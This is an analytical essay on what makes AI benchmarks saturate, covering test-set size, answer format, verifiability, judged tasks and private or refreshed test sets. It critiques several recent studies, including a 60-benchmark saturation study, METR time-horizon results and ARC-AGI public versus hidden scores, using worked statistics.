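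Akhtar and colleagues conclude in their slides that "cumulative exposure, not visibility, drives convergence." The paper describes exposure as repeated optimisation against the same test and the growing chance that its items end up in training data. Age is an imperfect measure of exposure because models also improve in general over time, so even a test no developer had seen would become easier. If optimisation were the main cause, heavily used benchmarks should saturate sooner than neglected ones of the same age, but the study found no clear sign of that. Its results fit general progress at least as well as they fit exposure.

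Under either explanation, age is no help in designing a benchmark, since every benchmark is new when it is released. Age is of some use in choosing among existing benchmarks, where people might prefer a recent one if they have no other information. The advantage is small, though, because the top models' scores were already close together on 43% of the youngest benchmarks.

### Documented faults

Akhtar and colleagues also recorded whether anyone had documented problems with a benchmark, such as wrong labels, bias or contamination. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9. The researchers suggest the link may exist because models exploit the faults, builders have become more careful over the years, or older tests have received more scrutiny.

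This property has the same weakness as age when used for forecasting. People find most faults after a benchmark's release, often because the test has become important enough for someone to audit it, so a benchmark with no documented problems may simply not have been checked.

An error rate for each benchmark would be more informative than a yes or no, but published rates need careful reading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives rates of invalid questions for nine benchmarks, from 2% on a mathematics section of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. That share can be much higher than the share of faulty questions in the whole test.

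### Test-set size

Benchmarks with more items have lower saturation indices, and the relationship persists when the researchers account for other properties. Part of the relationship comes from the formula for the index, exp(−R²). If the five scores stay the same, R² grows in proportion to the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the number of items doubles R² and squares the index.

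A benchmark with 500 items and an index of 0.70 barely counts as saturated. With the same scores, its index would be 0.49 ("moderate") if it had 2,000 items and 0.24 ("low") if it had 8,000. A study that uses this index would therefore find that larger benchmarks are less saturated even if size had no connection with the scores. Repeating the regression with the effective number of items set to 1 for every benchmark would remove test-set size from the index and show how much of the effect remains.

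Some of it probably would, because a larger test does reduce the role of chance. The S-shaped formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this helps as scores rise. For two models a small, fixed distance apart in capability:

- the gap between their scores is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the typical score;
- the standard error of that gap, by the textbook formula, is proportional to √(s(1 − s)/n);
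- the gap divided by its standard error is therefore proportional to √(n·s(1 − s)).

Four times as many items make up for a fourfold fall in s(1 − s), so the larger test would separate the two models as well at a score of 97.7% as the smaller one did at 90%. How many months that adds depends on how quickly models improve from 90% to 97.7%. The longer life also requires a nearly perfect answer key. MMLU has a ceiling of about 93%, so adding questions with the same error rate would do little to extend its life.

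Size is therefore one of the few properties in the study that a builder can choose and that has a clear mechanism for affecting how long a benchmark lasts. But adding items is expensive when each one needs an expert, and it will not help if a new model can solve everything in the set, because more items of the same kind are no harder.

### The joint regression

Akhtar and colleagues fitted a Bayesian regression, which estimates the effects of all the properties at once and gives a range of plausible values for each. The predictors were age, test-set size, measures of popularity, secrecy, answer format, templates, language, authorship and documented faults. The model explains 88% of the variation in the index (R² = 0.884). It also separates saturated benchmarks from unsaturated ones with a median AUROC of about 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

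Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the separate comparisons, in which the age trend was not significant and several other properties made no visible difference. One likely reason is that the model estimates many effects from only 60 cases. The appendix describes an interaction model, which includes effects for combinations of properties as well as for each property alone. In an ordinary regression with 60 cases, 12 columns of random numbers would explain about 20% of the variation on average, and 30 columns would explain about half. Bayesian methods can reduce this overfitting but don't eliminate it. The built-in link between test-set size and the index would improve the fit further.

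Both figures appear to describe how well the model fits the benchmarks used to estimate it. A builder needs to know how well it would predict the index of a new benchmark, and an R² of 0.88 is little evidence of that without a further test. The researchers could leave out one benchmark at a time, fit the model to the rest and compare the prediction with the actual index. They would have to leave out all six versions of MMLU together, because otherwise the prediction for each version would draw on the other five, which are closely related to it.

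The regression predicts an index of how close together the leading models were on one date, but a benchmark builder wants to know how long the benchmark will last. If one benchmark reached an index of 0.9 three months after release and another took five years, the regression would treat them as equally saturated. It does include age as a predictor, but this is the benchmark's age at the time of the study, not its lifespan.

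Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They write that their sample may overrepresent widely used benchmarks and that snapshots can miss how saturation develops. They also assume that a benchmark's properties stay the same after release, which is not always true. The leaderboards they used sometimes score the same test in different ways. They recommend collecting continuous leaderboard data and finding a way to tell real saturation from a temporary plateau.

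Akhtar and colleagues are less cautious in their slides, which list private test sets, open-ended formats and multilingual questions under the heading "Myth Busting" and describe saturation as "structural, not accidental". The study does show that none of these features reliably prevents saturation, since benchmarks that have them still saturate. But a study of 60 related benchmarks at one date can easily miss an effect that would matter to a benchmark builder, such as several extra months of use.

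### Other broad surveys

For *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected scores on 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The three parts of their index measure how well a benchmark separates models, how many capable models have a reported score on it, and its "anti-saturation", which is meant to indicate how long the benchmark can be expected to last.

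Anti-saturation is a weighted sum of current headroom (80%) and projected headroom (20%). Current headroom is 1 minus the average score, with stronger models given more weight. For the projection, Zhu and colleagues fit a straight line to the scores over time and extend it by a month:

projected headroom = 1 − (mean score + 30k)

Here k is the average gain per day, and the result cannot go below zero. Thirty days is very short for a longevity forecast, since even the fastest benchmarks to saturate in the earlier table lasted 18 months. The projection also makes up only about 7% of the final index, which helps explain why changing its length hardly affects the rankings.

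The projected figures are also odd, because a rise in headroom would mean that models were getting worse. The paper gives current and projected headroom for ten representative benchmarks, and the projection is higher for eight of them. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has a current headroom of 0.621 and a projected headroom of 0.665. This happens because the projection starts from a plain average, which weaker models pull down, whereas current headroom gives strong models more weight. The two numbers are therefore not comparable, and the difference between them doesn't measure how fast a benchmark is losing headroom.

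Zhu and colleagues checked their index against two groups of benchmarks. Seven that researchers widely regard as saturated averaged 0.225, and five that developers still use for frontier models averaged 0.605. They call this evidence of face validity, which is fair, since the index matches current opinion about which benchmarks are saturated. Testing whether it predicts longevity would require recording the index now and seeing which benchmarks saturate over the next year or two.

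The part of the index that measures separation has a different limitation. It covers the whole range of models, not just the leaders, and a benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones long after it has stopped separating the best from the second best. HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks in the saturated group, scores 0.55 on this measure, slightly higher than the 0.52 for ZeroBench, a very hard visual test with the most headroom of the ten.

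The best-known annual survey is Stanford HAI's AI Index. Its 2026 edition states that tests intended to be challenging for years are "saturated in months", and cites a gain of 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam. Later in the same chapter, it states that harder tests often remain useful for "only a few years". Both statements can be true of different tests, but neither is an average of measured lifespans.

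The survey's main chart shows the best score each year on 11 benchmarks as a percentage of human performance. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software, the best score rose from about 60% of human performance in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. The chart is good evidence that scores can rise very quickly, but it cannot show which benchmark properties slow that rise, because it covers few benchmarks and measures scores against human performance, which models exceed on some tests long before those tests saturate.

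### What a study of lifespans would need

No published study seems to have followed a large set of benchmarks from release to saturation and related their lifespans to what was known on release day. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the 60-benchmark study, aimed to sort benchmarks into "fast" and "slow" groups by their score histories, according to the documentation for its code, EvalEval's *Benchmark Saturation*. The published comparisons instead use the index at a single date. The documentation also describes MATH as still challenging, although the paper gives MATH's 500-problem subset an index of 0.92.

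A proper study would need dated scores, a single definition of saturation and an estimate of each benchmark's ceiling. It would also have to include benchmarks that have not saturated yet, as the Kaplan–Meier method does. Because the pace of AI progress changes, researchers would need to compare benchmarks released at about the same time, or measure lifespan by how much models improved instead of by the calendar. They could measure that improvement on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, whose method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months in simulations.

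The hardest requirement to meet may be having enough benchmarks. Suppose half of them have some property that doubles the rate at which benchmarks saturate. Researchers would need about 65 saturated benchmarks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, according to a standard formula from medical statistics. With 29, they would have that chance only if the property multiplied the rate by at least about 2.8.

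Smaller effects would still matter to benchmark builders. A property that cut the rate of saturation by a third would extend a typical lifespan from 18 months to 27, if the rate stayed constant over time. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 190 saturated benchmarks, more than three times as many as Akhtar and colleagues had in their whole sample.

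## Answer format and automatic checking

Builders who want a benchmark to last often begin by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, but the new answers may be just as easy to check. Many mathematics problems have a single number as their answer, and a program can mark that number as quickly as a letter from A to D. Answer format is separate from verifiability (how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can check an answer), and both closed-ended and open-ended answers can be easy or hard to check.

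| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed-ended** | GPQA: a program compares the chosen letter with the key | Does a new diet improve health, yes or no? The answer takes years to establish |
| **Open-ended** | MATH-500: a program compares the final answer with the key | Design a useful new test for AI models: experts have to judge the result |

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a diet as an example of a proposal that takes seconds to state and years to test. He adds that doing some of the work in advance can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and thorough test cases make code easy to mark. But preparing a correct key can be hard. Marking an answer to Humanity's Last Exam against its key takes almost no time, yet experts dispute many of the answers in the key.

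### The case against multiple choice

Akhtar and colleagues set out the usual argument that a list of options turns a hard problem into a choice among a few candidates. A model can guess, rule out implausible options, exploit a habit of the question writers (such as making C the right answer too often), or recall a question and its options from its training data. All of these raise scores, so the top models should reach the ceiling sooner.

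Guessing is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a model can solve a share k of the questions without any help from the options, and has a chance g of picking the right option on each of the others. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)g.

GPQA has four options, so g is 25% for a model that guesses at random. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 had the best score, 38.8%, which corresponds to a k of 18%. Grok 4 later scored 87.7%, which corresponds to a k of 84%. Guessing added about 20 points to the early score and about 4 to the later one, so guessing matters least near the top of the scale, where saturation happens.

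The table converts this into months, assuming that k follows the S-shaped curve described earlier and rises from 10% to 90% over two years of steady progress. It shows when the model's score, including lucky guesses, would reach 90%.

| Chance of being right on an unsolved question | Value of k needed for a score of 90% | Months to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (open-ended) | 90% | 24.0 |
| 10% (ten options) | 89% | 23.4 |
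| 25% (four options) | 87% | 22.2 |
| 50% (two of four options ruled out) | 80% | 19.6 |
| 70% (strong cues in the options) | 67% | 15.8 |

Random guessing among four options shortens the benchmark's life by less than two months. It also makes the top models slightly harder to tell apart, because it shrinks the gap between their scores by a quarter while reducing the random error near the top by only about 13%. A four-option test therefore needs about a third more questions than an open-ended one to distinguish these models equally well.

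Elimination could shorten a benchmark's life more. If a model can rule out two wrong options on every question it cannot solve, it will get half of those questions right, and the benchmark will lose more than four months. That is probably close to a worst case for a carefully written test, because the questions a frontier model cannot solve tend to be the hardest ones, and a good question writer gives those tempting wrong answers.

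Cues in the answer options could do the most damage. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues showing that models can overfit to some multiple-choice benchmarks so much that they pick the right option without reading the question. This can happen when, for example, the right answer is usually longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones. If such cues let a model correctly answer 70% of the questions it could not otherwise solve, the benchmark would lose about a third of its life. The study does not establish how much frontier models rely on these cues in practice. Builders can check for the problem before release by giving models the options without the questions. If the models do much better than chance, the options need rewriting.

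### What MMLU-Pro changed

MMLU-Pro, the 2024 successor to MMLU, has harder questions and up to ten options per question instead of four. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the extra options alone could have lowered scores. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, which corresponds to a k of 85% if it guessed at random on the rest. With ten options it would have scored 86.4%, a drop of 2.3 points. GPT-3, which scored 43.9%, would have dropped by 11 points.

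GPT-4o's score would drop more if it had been eliminating options. If it could always rule out half of them, going from four options to ten would lower its score from 88.7% to about 82%. Even then, a small improvement would bring it back to 88.7%. Extra options also help only if they are plausible, and nine plausible wrong answers are harder to write than three.

Any fall of much more than seven points would therefore have to come mainly from the harder questions. Because the builders made both changes at once, comparing scores on the two benchmarks cannot separate their effects. A cleaner experiment would test the same models on the same questions with four options, ten options and none, then repeat the test as new models came out.

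### Formats compared across benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks in their sample. The two groups were similar in age (p = 0.40), so a difference in age is unlikely to have obscured an effect of format. Format had no reliable effect in the joint regression either.

With groups of this size, a study can miss a large difference. If about half the benchmarks in each group are saturated, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 13 points, so equal rates in the sample would be compatible with a true gap of about 25 points in either direction. The study is reasonable evidence against the idea that open-ended benchmarks hardly ever saturate, but it could not have detected a difference of two months.

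The open-ended group is also very mixed. Akhtar and colleagues recorded each benchmark's output as either multiple choice or free-form, and the free-form label covers a one-number answer in MATH-500, a software fix in SWE-bench and a translation in WMT. A program can check the number with near certainty. The usual automatic score for a translation measures overlap with a reference text, which is a poor guide to quality when there are many good ways to translate a sentence. Akhtar and colleagues also recorded how each benchmark is scored, including whether a language model acts as the judge, but they had no hypothesis about ease of checking. If ease of checking affects lifespan, a comparison by format could easily hide the effect.

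MATH-500, which is open-ended, has done no better than GPQA, which is multiple-choice. The index formula gives GPQA about 0.80 on the scores in the study, compared with 0.92 for MATH-500. In the Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham recalled that some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were completely saturated when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, while GPQA was not. He credited the effort GPQA's builders put into their questions. MATH-500 lasted about as long as GPQA, counting from when its 500 problems were selected.

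Changing the answer format can lower every model's score without extending a benchmark's lifespan much. Without lucky guesses, Grok 4's 87.7% on GPQA would have been about 84%. If the next generation of models gains four points, the open-ended version lasts only one generation longer, and developers release new models every few months.

Open-ended answers also introduce marking errors. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had faulty tests, which rejected working code. Some tests required details that the task had never mentioned. Such errors lower the highest score a model can reach, and they can give the best models similar scores before they have mastered the tasks. A builder who replaces multiple choice with programming tasks that have faulty tests may lose as much from marking errors as they gain from the new format.

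### Templates

A template is a fixed pattern that a builder fills in to produce many items, such as "What is the capital of ...?" with a different country each time. The argument against templates, which resembles the one against multiple choice, is that items with the same pattern share regularities that models may learn instead of the underlying skill.

Akhtar and colleagues compared 14 templated benchmarks with 46 others and found no significant difference in saturation (p = 0.10). If templates had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. With only 14 templated benchmarks, even a 25-point gap in saturation rates would not have been significant, so the result is only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

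A yes-or-no label for whether a benchmark uses templates is rather crude, because templates differ in what they let a builder vary. Changing the country in a question about capitals leaves the difficulty about the same, but a template that asks for the sum of two numbers can produce anything from one-digit to 900-digit addition. A builder with the second kind of template can make harder items whenever models master the current ones, which may matter more for the benchmark's lifespan than whether the wording repeats.

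### Checkable answers as training rewards

Verifiability could affect lifespan through training. Wei calls his version of the idea "verifier's law". It states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable, he means that a task meets five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
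- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- a checker can handle many solutions at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for the same problem, and four pass the tests. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common version of the method, each passing program counts as 0.75 above average and each failing one as 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed and less likely to write ones like those that failed.

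Nobody has to read any of the programs, so a developer can repeat this on a vast number of problems. Wei thinks this is the main reason verifiability matters, because a network learns most when it can take many training steps and gets a lot of information from each one. The developer can train on similar problems that have their own answer keys or tests, so a benchmark can saturate quickly even if its items never leak.

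If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. An automatic check is therefore of little use to developers while a problem is far beyond their models. Once a model succeeds occasionally, it can learn from the problem and scores can rise quickly. This may be one cause of the flat stretches followed by bursts that earlier studies found in benchmark records.

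Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify, and that models have solved them. But he also observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that didn't meet them would have struggled to become popular. This leaves hardly any hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. We would see the same record if models had been improving at everything and researchers had measured only what was easy to grade.

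The law is also hard to test as a forecast of lifespan, because "solvable" excludes any task that models never manage. The essay's most definite prediction is that AI will solve every solvable problem meeting all five conditions "in the next few years", which is too vague for someone planning a benchmark. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems shows that a problem can be easy to check and still be extremely hard. Each of its mathematics problems comes with a program that checks proposed solutions, but no human had solved the problems when the builders chose them.

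### Whether progress is faster where checking is easy

If the law is right, progress should have sped up most on checkable tasks once developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

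One measure in that analysis, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate in the same way. It tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and a program can score the results. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on its setup, which gives models no external tools. It also notes that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to detect. If Epoch AI's suggestion about training is right, easy checking makes fast progress possible, but developers also have to choose to train on that type of task. A builder would then need to know developers' plans as well as the test set's properties to predict how long a benchmark will last.

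This training has also had a smaller effect than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on easily verified programming tasks. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August. Developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, but no very large jump followed. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

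That is still enough to shorten a benchmark's life considerably. The builder in the earlier example, whose tasks are eight times as long as the ones models can do at release, would have about 21 months at the old rate and about 13 at the 2025 rate. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would leave about 11 months. These figures don't isolate the effect of verifiability, because METR's time horizon comes largely from software tasks with automatic scoring. Without a similar series for judged work, we can't tell how much of the acceleration was specific to checkable tasks.

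### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed, is about as checkable as a benchmark can be. The model has to write its own version of an existing command-line program, which should produce exactly the same output as the original. It receives the program's documentation but not its source code, and it can run the original without limit to see what output each input produces.

These tasks meet Wei's conditions very well. They also let the model check its own work during the attempt, which it can't do when only the graders have the answer key. If its program prints the wrong output, the model can see the error, fix the program and try again. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, thinks this feedback lets models keep working for many times the length of their context window (the amount of text they can process at once), because it shows roughly how much is left to do.

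Models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark's release. By the May 2026 podcast, the hardest task that models could definitely complete was rewriting a converter for Markdown, a simple formatting language. The original converter has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rewrite it without AI, but called this guess extremely speculative.

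The largest programs in the set had about 100,000 lines. The best models had made substantial progress on them but had not finished, even after processing hundreds of millions to a billion tokens (pieces of text). His best guess was that they would succeed with a larger budget. The date such a benchmark saturates therefore depends partly on how much evaluators will spend on each attempt.

MirrorCode supports Wei's view that models quickly learn to solve precise, checkable tasks, but it also suggests a way to make a checkable benchmark last. The same setup works for a program of ten lines or ten million, and Adamczewski mentions the Linux kernel as an example of the upper end. If models could already handle 100,000 lines and that limit doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach ten million in about two years. This is only an illustration, because lines of code are a loose measure of difficulty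 and nobody knows whether progress in program size will keep pace with METR's time horizon. Still, a builder might do better to give an automatically scored benchmark larger tasks than to make its answers harder to check.

### Tasks that people have to judge

METR's November 2026 update includes both checkable and judged tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

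Models did less well on the judged tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument can be closed-ended, since it may only require choosing a number, but a simple answer format does not make the right answer easy to establish.

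Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than real usefulness to METR's staff, or the two findings would conflict. Still, that much progress in a year gives little reason to expect judged tasks to stay out of reach for long.

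It is hard to tell whether that progress is slower than progress on checkable tasks. A time horizon that rises from 1 hour to 27 has doubled almost five times, but nobody can say how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above", so a benchmark builder can't extrapolate these verbal ratings to a saturation date. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

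The tasks differ in more than how people check them. Designing a good evaluation requires a sense of which questions are worth asking, which might be hard for models even with a perfect automatic judge. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. But Newsroom America describes METR's tasks as both easier and more verifiable, so the gap could come from either difference or both, and people disagree about what it means.

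### Whether judged benchmarks last longer

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, measures performance on ordinary professional work. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Leaving ties aside, a model as good as the professionals would win half the comparisons and a better model would win more, so a benchmark of this kind can remain useful after models reach human level.

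Mistakes by the judges would use up some of that room. Suppose each judge picks the worse piece of work 20% of the time. If a model's work is really better in a share w of the comparisons, its expected score is

score = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w.

If judges pick the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons, a model that is better every time scores only 80%. As with faulty answer keys, a rule that sets saturation at 90% would never count this benchmark as saturated, even after it had stopped separating the best models. The errors also shrink a true gap of ten points between two models to six. In the middle of the scale, evaluators would need about 2.8 times as many comparisons to tell the models apart as reliably as with perfect judges.

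A judged benchmark can appear to last longer simply because it is noisier. The saturation index has the opposite problem, because noisy judging pushes the top scores together and can make a test look saturated too early. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their error formula does not suit judge-based scores, which need their own error estimates. Anyone comparing the lifespans of judged and automatically scored benchmarks would have to measure how often judges disagree and correct for it.

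Human grading may still help a benchmark last longer, despite the noise. If experts need an hour to assess each piece of work, a developer cannot use them to reward millions of training attempts. That should slow progress on the task, though only until someone finds a faster way to check it. Wei's point about doing the work in advance applies here, since a detailed marking guide or a language model trained to imitate expert judges could supply a training reward. This reward would be less reliable than a unit test, but models might still learn a good deal from it. Builders who publish an automatic judge to make their benchmark cheaper to run may therefore be giving developers a way to train on the task.

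Judged benchmarks could also outlast others because their scores need not have a maximum. If judges compare models with each other rather than with a fixed human standard, a better model can always score higher. The test then works as long as the judges can tell which answer is better, which gets harder as the models surpass them. Checking work can already take longer than producing it, as Wei suggests may be true of fact-checking an essay.

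## Private and refreshed test sets

Builders can also try to extend a benchmark's life by hiding its items or replacing them regularly. Both methods are meant to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. Developers train models on much of the public internet, so test items published there may end up in the training data of later models. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark items.

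Information about a test can reach a model in several ways, and secrecy blocks only one of them.

| What leaks | How it happens | Does hiding the items stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The items | Questions or answers enter the training data | Yes, if the developer cannot see them either |
| The style of task | Developers train on similar tasks of their own | No, because a few published examples are enough |
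| The scores | Developers test many versions and keep the best | No, but limiting the number of tests helps |

Hiding items from developers is harder than hiding them from the public, because an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's servers to test its model. The ARC Prize Foundation deals with this by keeping two separate sets of its ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, and programs that run without internet access on a fully private one (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024, *ARC Prize 2024*).

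### How much life a leak could cost

A remembered answer raises a score in the same way as a lucky guess on a multiple-choice test, so the same formula applies, with the chance of a lucky guess replaced by the share of items the model can't solve but whose answers it remembers. In the earlier example, the share of items a model can solve unaided rises from 10% to 90% over 24 months. If the model also remembers the answers to a quarter of the items it can't solve, it would score 90% after about 22 months. If it remembers half, it would reach that score after just under 20 months, and if it remembers 80%, after 12.

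A small leak therefore shortens a benchmark's life only slightly, although training on nearly all the answers could end it immediately. The example leaves out training on similar tasks, which raises the share of items a model can solve without having seen the answers.

### Private and public benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that builders should not rely on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

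Suppose secrecy gave perfect protection, so that none of the four was saturated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated and 31 were not. The chance that four benchmarks picked at random would all be unsaturated is

(31/60) × (30/59) × (29/58) × (28/57) = 6.5%.

This is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a two-sided test, which also allows for private benchmarks doing worse, gives 11%. If the researchers had counted only saturated benchmarks, they could not have found a significant result, however well secrecy worked.

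The study also compared saturation index values, which hold more information than a yes-or-no measure. If the four private benchmarks had the lowest values of all 60, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in 490,000. A smaller advantage would still be easy to miss. Even if the index values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the private group's average would have to be about 0.42 lower for the difference to be detected 80% of the time.

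A more reliable comparison would need many more private benchmarks. If keeping test sets private cut the share of saturated benchmarks from 50% to 25%, researchers would need about 58 private and 58 public benchmarks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If secrecy does little to delay saturation, the reason may be that developers can still prepare for hidden questions when they are of the same kind as the published examples. Akhtar and colleagues give this explanation in their slides. It is plausible, but their comparison does not test it, because that would require comparing private benchmarks whose tasks change with private ones whose tasks stay the same.

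### Hidden versions of the same test

Comparing a public test with a hidden version of the same test avoids many of the differences between unrelated benchmarks. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes how some evaluators publish some of the tasks, keep the rest private and check whether models do better on the published ones.

An early example is GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school mathematics problems that Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K. Some families of smaller models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had learned from GSM8K's items or close copies. The leading models did about as well on both sets. Keeping GSM8K private would have made some smaller models' scores fairer, but the leading models would probably have saturated it at about the same time.

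The figures below, from the 2024 ARC-AGI competition, provide a similar comparison between 400 public and 100 semi-private puzzles. The first three rows are systems that researchers built for the puzzles, and the others are commercial models with a plain prompt.

| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
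| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system is better suited to the public tasks than to tasks of that kind in general. Only the system by Akyürek and colleagues exceeds that limit. The plainly prompted models also scored about 4 points higher on the public set, which may be a little easier. Subtracting those 4 points leaves the Akyürek system with a gap of about 11 points, or two standard errors. Its public score exaggerated its ability, but most of the other gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

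The second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows how fast scores can rise on hidden items. In May 2025 the best models scored 3.0% on its semi-private set, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026 another system reached 72.9%, according to its developer's paper, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026).

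Land's system scored 76.1% on the public set, and the 3-point difference from its semi-private score is well within the noise for sets of 120 tasks. Some of the semi-private tasks may have leaked through company servers, but nothing in these scores suggests that the system depended on having seen the public items. Keeping the tasks secret did not prevent scores from rising 70 points in less than nine months.

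FrontierMath's main scores come from problems that are private for most developers but largely open to OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50.

Evaluators could test whether this access helped by comparing an OpenAI model's scores on the two groups of problems. But with only 50 held-out problems, the gap for a model scoring around 40% would have to be about 15 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. The two groups would also have to be equally hard, which evaluators could check with other companies' models.

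### Practising without the items

Hidden items can become easier because developers can make their own versions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that this kind of preparation has helped models on both versions of ARC-AGI. The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a simple way to do it:

1. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles like the published ones.
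2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeats the process.

Developers can generate millions of practice puzzles to train a model. If these cover the possible rules densely enough, a hidden test puzzle will usually resemble one the model has trained on, even if nobody leaked the test. Checking answers automatically takes little work, so a private test with easily checked answers may be easier to prepare for than one that needs expert judges.

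The evidence that this happened is suggestive. ARC-AGI encodes each colour as a number, and the evaluators' prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. The model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. That material could be entirely public, so the example does not show that hidden puzzles leaked. The researchers also say they cannot tell whether the preparation was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

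In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish such preparation from training on leaked test data and do not regard it as malpractice. A developer who wants a model to write good code will naturally train it on coding problems. But if one developer has trained more on the kind of task in a test, its model may score higher than an equally capable one, even when the test set is private.

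The ARC Prize Foundation responded by making the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones, and the private games use a wider range of mechanics. The builders consider two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

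Variety matters because preparation for one game can be almost useless on another, even within the same benchmark. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. A scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score stayed at 0%.

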